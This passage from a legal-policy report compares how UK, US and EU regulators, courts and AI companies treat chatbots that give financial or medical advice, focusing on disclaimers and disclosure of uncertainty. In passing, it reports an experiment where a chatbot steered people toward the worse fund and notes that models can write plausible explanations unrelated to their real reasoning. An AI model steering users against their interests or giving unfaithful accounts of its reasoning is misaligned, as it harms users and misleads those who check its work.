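Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the regulator's reply in an October speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). The FCA was including six of the review's seven recommendations in its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Rusu asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice, but the FCA set no deadline. The regulator also published examples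 of good and poor practice for firms, but these add no new requirements.

Three days after the speech, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, told Professional Adviser that the FCA does not plan to ask for new legislation (*FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). Professional Adviser also reported that Rusu had described the aim as "not simply to expand our remit", but to make the existing boundary clear.

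There is a reasonable case for this restraint. Only about 9% of UK consumers receive traditional regulated advice, and a rule that led chatbots to stop discussing money could leave many of the others with less help. AI also changes faster than Parliament can legislate. But a company outside the FCA's perimeter breaks no FCA rule if it ignores a request for disclaimers. A notice that a chatbot is unregulated might correct the mistake that 44% of young investors made, but users would still not know which of its answers are doubtful.

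Delay could also make intervention harder. Mills warns that chatbot companies may start to earn money from referrals and paid placement, and that these arrangements could become established before oversight catches up. In an experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot easily steered people to the worse of two funds. An authorised bank that did this to its customers would have to answer to the FCA, but a general chatbot company might have to answer only under consumer law, which Mills says may provide redress in some cases.

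### When a US chatbot becomes an investment adviser

US law uses a different test. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as someone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others on the value of securities, such as shares, bonds and funds, or on whether to buy or sell them. Much of the money advice that people get from chatbots falls outside the Act, however personal it is, because it concerns other matters, such as credit card debt or the choice between an S corporation and a limited liability company.

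The Act also excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications with a general and regular circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court considered how far this exclusion goes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an adviser after he was convicted of several offences, including taking a client's money. He kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC tried to stop him.

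The Court ruled for Lowe because his newsletters were impersonal. Every subscriber received the same commentary, with no advice fitted to their own portfolio or needs. The newsletters also had to be genuine, offering disinterested analysis rather than promotion, and appear regularly rather than whenever the publisher saw a chance to move the market. The exclusion presumably applied as long as communication with subscribers stayed impersonal.

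A chatbot's answer to "What is an index fund?" is quite like an article in Lowe's newsletter. Its answer to the man of 41 isn't, because it used his age and savings to recommend a sum and a product, and nobody else will read it. Lowe's test was easy to apply to a newsletter because subscribers either all got the same text or didn't, but a chatbot can move from general to personal advice within one conversation, whenever a user adds a personal detail.

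The company could still argue that subscribers pay for a general tool, not for investment advice, and that it receives no compensation from people who use the free version. It might also rely on the constitutional protection of free speech. The Court decided *Lowe* on the wording of the Act and avoided the constitutional question, so the decision offers only limited guidance on that argument.

If the Act applied, the company would owe its users a fiduciary duty and have to disclose all material facts. A serious doubt about whether a recommendation suits a user could easily be material, so this duty is one of the stronger legal grounds for requiring companies to disclose uncertainty.

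The Investment Advisers Act gives clients only a limited way to enforce the duties it imposes on advisers. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can sue under the Act to cancel an advisory contract and recover what they paid the adviser, but can't claim damages for their losses. A man who paid $20 for a month's subscription and lost $5,000 on the advice could recover about $20 that way. The SEC can bring its own case, and the client may have claims under state law.

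In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on brokers and advisers that use predictive analytics, a category broad enough to include AI that guides investors' choices. Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise conflicts that put their interests ahead of their clients', rather than just disclose them. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others.

The rule would not have required firms to disclose uncertainty or covered chatbot companies that were not brokers or advisers. It would have mattered most for cases like the bank's chatbot in Greubel's experiment, where telling investors about the bank's interest made no clear difference to their choices. Registered advisers owe a duty of loyalty even without the rule.

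### Software for doctors

In medicine, US law asks whether a doctor can check the advice. The Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Since 2016, federal law has excluded some decision support for health professionals, provided it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
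2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A program that suggests a diagnosis from a doctor's notes and shows which symptoms and guidelines it used might meet all four criteria. A program that reads a mammogram fails the first, even if it shows clearly how it reached its result.

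The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance on how it applies these conditions recommended that software describe its logic, the data behind it and its validation results in plain language. It also recommended showing relevant unknowns, such as missing or unexpected patient data. Software that did this could alert a doctor that the record of the man with back pain doesn't list his other medicines, which is close to the signal that would help in his case.

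These recommendations don't bind developers, although a developer who ignores them may find it harder to show that the fourth condition is met. They cover the information behind a piece of advice, but not a calibrated probability that the advice is right.

Under the 2022 version of the guidance, software generally had to offer a list of options to qualify for the exclusion. The FDA relaxed this in January 2026. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single option, if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. That is sensible when the alternatives are plainly worse, since a padded list would suggest doubt that doesn't exist. But if the software is wrong that only one option is appropriate, the doctor sees no other option to consider.

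The test of independent review has a more general weakness, because it covers whether doctors can check a recommendation but not whether they do. The trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial could check GPT-4o's recommendations, but errors in the recommendations still lowered the physicians' scores. The FDA's guidance does account for time pressure, treating urgency as a reason to doubt that a professional can review the basis for a recommendation.

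A language model's explanation may not help much either, because the model can write plausible reasons that don't reflect how it reached its answer. A doctor can usefully check those reasons against the patient's notes and medical references, but that doesn't reveal what the model overlooked.

### Software for patients

The exclusion covers only recommendations to health professionals. Software intended to diagnose patients or tell them which treatment to use can therefore be a medical device even if it fully explains its reasoning. This makes sense because patients usually can't review the medical basis for advice. The FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against many low-risk products, and the rules don't cover products that only encourage a healthy lifestyle.

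The maker's intention matters a great deal in deciding whether software is a medical device. An app sold as "your personal pain doctor" that tells the man with the sore back to take ibuprofen would probably be one. If a general chatbot gives him the same reply, its developer can say it never intended the chatbot to treat anyone. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it described the product as support for medical care and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

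The FDA doesn't have to accept such a statement, since it can also consider advertising and other evidence of a company's intent. But the test gives companies a reason to disclaim medical use while still letting the chatbot answer medical questions. If the FDA did treat a product as a device, its labelling would need adequate directions and warnings. Those could describe the product's overall accuracy, but an individual answer might still show the patient no sign of uncertainty.

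### AI that claims to have a licence

Several US states have addressed the simpler problem of software that poses as a professional. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends the state's bans on falsely claiming a healthcare licence to companies that develop or deploy AI. Their advertising and their AI's output may not use terms that imply a licensed person is providing the care or advice. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and the state's licensing boards can act on it.

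Another California law, AB 3030, covers clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. They must say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. In 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

None of these three laws requires anyone to disclose uncertainty, though they do remove a false reason for trusting AI advice. A chatbot that replied "I'm an AI, not a doctor. You can take ibuprofen with food for a few days" would satisfy AB 489, but the man still wouldn't learn that the advice depends on his other medicines.

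### Accuracy and automation bias in the EU

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the main laws that explicitly mentions over-reliance. Article 13 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to give instructions that state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, providers must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. For a diagnostic tool, the instructions might show that it does worse on rare diseases.

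Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, ignore or reverse their output, and remain aware of automation bias. The Act singles out systems that give people recommendations for their decisions, which includes decision-support systems.

These articles require disclosure of uncertainty about the system as a whole. A tool's instructions could state that it is right 90% of the time, and the tool could still present every answer with equal confidence. A requirement to "remain aware" of automation bias may not reduce it much, since even training didn't prevent it in Qazi's first trial.

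Article 13 also directs this information to the "deployer", the organisation or professional that uses the system. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a patient using diagnostic software at home would have no right under that article to the accuracy figures a hospital would receive for the same software.

Much AI advice isn't high-risk under the Act. The high-risk category includes most AI that works as a medical device and needs an outside body's assessment, along with AI for emergency triage. In finance, it covers assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not recommending a pension fund. Articles 13 and 14 would not normally apply to a general chatbot that its provider doesn't intend for these purposes, and the provider would only have to make sure users know they are dealing with AI.

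The Act originally applied these two articles to triage, credit and insurance systems from 2 August 2026, and to medical devices a year later. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. A doctor using diagnostic AI therefore can't yet rely on either article.

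Compensation comes from other EU laws. A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury or property damage caused by a defective product without proving the maker was careless. They can't claim for a purely financial loss, so the directive might help a patient who bled after taking ibuprofen but not a saver who chose the wrong fund.

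Even the patient might have difficulty. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a painful skin reaction. The court held that the advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because it was a service and not part of the printed paper. The new directive also says that information is not a product. A chatbot company could argue that a bad answer is information, and the patient could reply that the answer came from a defect in the software. The directive's text doesn't clearly settle which is right.

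### The AI companies' own policies

AI companies also set rules on professional advice, mostly for the people who use their models. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Some users took this to mean ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions, but OpenAI said the model's behaviour had not changed.

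Read literally, the policy would bar a business from selling automated medical advice built on OpenAI's model without a doctor's involvement. It gives much less protection to someone who consults ChatGPT directly, because that person is both the user and the recipient of the advice. OpenAI also tells users in its terms not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice.

Anthropic sets stricter requirements for businesses that use its models to advise consumers in areas such as healthcare, law and finance. A qualified professional must review the content before it reaches the consumer, and the business must disclose that it used AI. Google, in its terms for generative AI, tells people not to rely on the technology for medical, financial or other professional advice.

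Professional review could catch errors that a consumer would miss. But none of these policies guarantees users a confidence level for each answer, and a company that finds a breach typically restricts or closes the account, which doesn't compensate anyone who followed bad advice. Telling people not to rely on medical answers is also in tension with launching a health product, and terms that few users read are a poor way to resolve it.

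### Disclaimers and defects in court

Courts have dealt more with other harms from chatbots than with wrong doses or bad investments, but a 2025 defamation case in Georgia shows how a disclaimer can help protect a company. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. The journalist had also quickly found that it was false.

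A court might treat medical advice differently. The journalist had the real legal complaint and could check the answer against it, while the man with the sore back has nothing to compare his answer with. Defamation also depends on how a reader would understand a statement, whereas an injury claim would depend on whether the company failed to take reasonable care or sold a defective product. Still, the ruling gives companies a reason to keep a general warning on every answer.

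In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including claims of defective design, and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court made no final ruling on whether the company was liable.

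Garcia's claim concerned a chatbot's relationship with a child, not mistaken advice, but its legal argument could also apply to advice. A patient might argue that a medical chatbot is defective if it recommends drugs without asking about other medicines, just as a saver might argue that an adviser was negligent for not asking about debts. The patient would still have to prove that asking would have prevented the injury.

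Regulators can act on exaggerated claims before anyone is harmed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, and used it against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had not tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. An order that became final in 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits and stop making such claims without evidence.

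The same reasoning would apply to a company that advertised its chatbot as equal to a doctor without testing it. It might also apply to a company that knew its medical answers were often wrong but let users think they were reliable, because leaving out an important fact can be deceptive. The FTC would then have to show that omitting the uncertainty was deceptive, which is harder than proving a slogan false. Users can't sue under this federal law themselves.

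### Coverage and remedies

| Rule | Who is covered | What they must disclose | What a misled user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Consumer Duty | Firms the FCA has authorised | What customers need for an informed decision, which can include uncertainty | Complain to the firm, then to the ombudsman |
| FCA's request for disclaimers | General chatbot companies, voluntarily | The limits of financial information and advice, but not the doubt in each answer | Use consumer law or go to court, with no route through the ombudsman |
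| US Investment Advisers Act | Paid advisers on securities, but not impersonal publishers | All material facts, which can include uncertainty | Cancel the contract and recover fees, or try a claim under state law |
| FDA's test for doctors' software | Makers of decision support for health professionals | The basis for a recommendation, with missing data flagged if they follow the guidance | Bring a claim against the doctor or the maker under state law |
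| FDA's device rules for patients' software | Makers that intend it for diagnosis or treatment | Directions and warnings, but not the doubt in each answer | Report the problem to the FDA or bring a claim under state law |
| California's AB 489 | Developers and deployers of AI | Nothing about uncertainty, but they must not imply that a licensed person is advising | Complain to a licensing board |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Overall accuracy and its limits, to professional users | Complain to a national authority |
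| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026 | No separate duty, though a missing warning can help show a defect | Claim for injury or damaged property, but not for lost savings alone |
| US ban on deceptive practices | Most businesses | Facts whose omission would mislead customers, which might include uncertainty | Complain to the FTC, which may obtain refunds |
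| AI companies' policies | Users and businesses that build on the models | AI use, in some cases, but not the doubt in each answer | Report a breach, with no right to compensation from the policy itself |
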